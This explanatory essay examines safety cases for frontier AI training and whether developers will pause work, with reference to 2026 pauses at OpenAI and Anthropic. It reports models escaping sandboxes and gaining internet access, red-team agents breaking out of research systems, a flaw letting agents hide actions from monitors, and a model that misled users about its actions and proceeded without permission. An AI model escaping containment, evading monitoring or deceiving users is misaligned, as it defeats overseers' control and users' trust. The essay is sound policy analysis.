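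*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. The distinction became important in 2026, when agents that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

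According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines include several ways to look for gaps in the argument. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, training pauses automatically. This last rule would not have helped on 27 June, because OpenAI's staff responded to the alert but let the test continue.

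A safety case can still miss a hazard. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An independent review later found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A dissenting report would help counter such an assumption, provided the dissenter has the time and standing to challenge colleagues.

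In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but worries that they rely on enumeration. He doubts that following all of them would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The worry applies most to arguments like "we listed these dangers and dealt with each". It applies less to "the model has no network connection", because a model without a connection can't use the network for any purpose, including those nobody has thought of. The developer still has to find every connection, though.

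Mowshowitz also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems sensible, because if a safeguard stops 99 attempts out of 100, a developer who investigates only the successful ones ignores 99 per cent of the evidence.

### Can developers stop?

Requiring a safety case does little unless the developer will stop when the case is not good enough. AI companies stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox.

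On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated where OpenAI had meant to isolate them, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

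So the pause uncovered some faults that had not been listed. One was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that also affected systems outside OpenAI. But the pause could not show how many faults remained. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a separate review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

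OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. This decision was separate from the training pause and concerned a different model, though news reports tended to merge the two. The cancellation is weaker evidence than the pause that a company will accept a loss for safety, because an assistant that misleads its users is also a bad product. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further training, so it had not lost all the work.

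Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it, and OpenAI's 11 days are about an eighth.

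Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait adds slack between generations of models, as spacing does between aircraft. If a company finished a model every three months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by up to 16 per cent.

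These cases show that developers can stop for days or weeks, but they give little evidence about whether a developer would stop for a year, or while a rival was clearly ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement, since America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

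### Paying for the margin

The margins cost money and cause delays. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing at 20 per cent during development and predicts longer waits for customers who want new agents. OpenAI says its stricter requirements slow its releases, and Scripps News reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" at Anthropic.

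People who doubt that such margins will last point to competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, approved of the company's decision to take more time but described the leading companies as "locked in a race". She questioned whether the public could trust companies with a competitor close behind to judge risk as the public would (interview in WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026).

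Something similar happened at NASA, although the space shuttle had no commercial rival. Dulac and colleagues quote an account of how the agency had to fly more missions to justify its funding. The faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing, and fears about the budget gradually weakened important procedures. Each cut may look reasonable on its own, but if managers trim a safety margin by 10 per cent a year and nothing goes wrong, less than half of it remains after seven years.

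A common rule would help, because a company that waits falls less far behind if its rivals have to wait too. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. But a rule works only if outsiders can check whether companies obey it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The author still believes the delay was real, because Anthropic had already described it in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.
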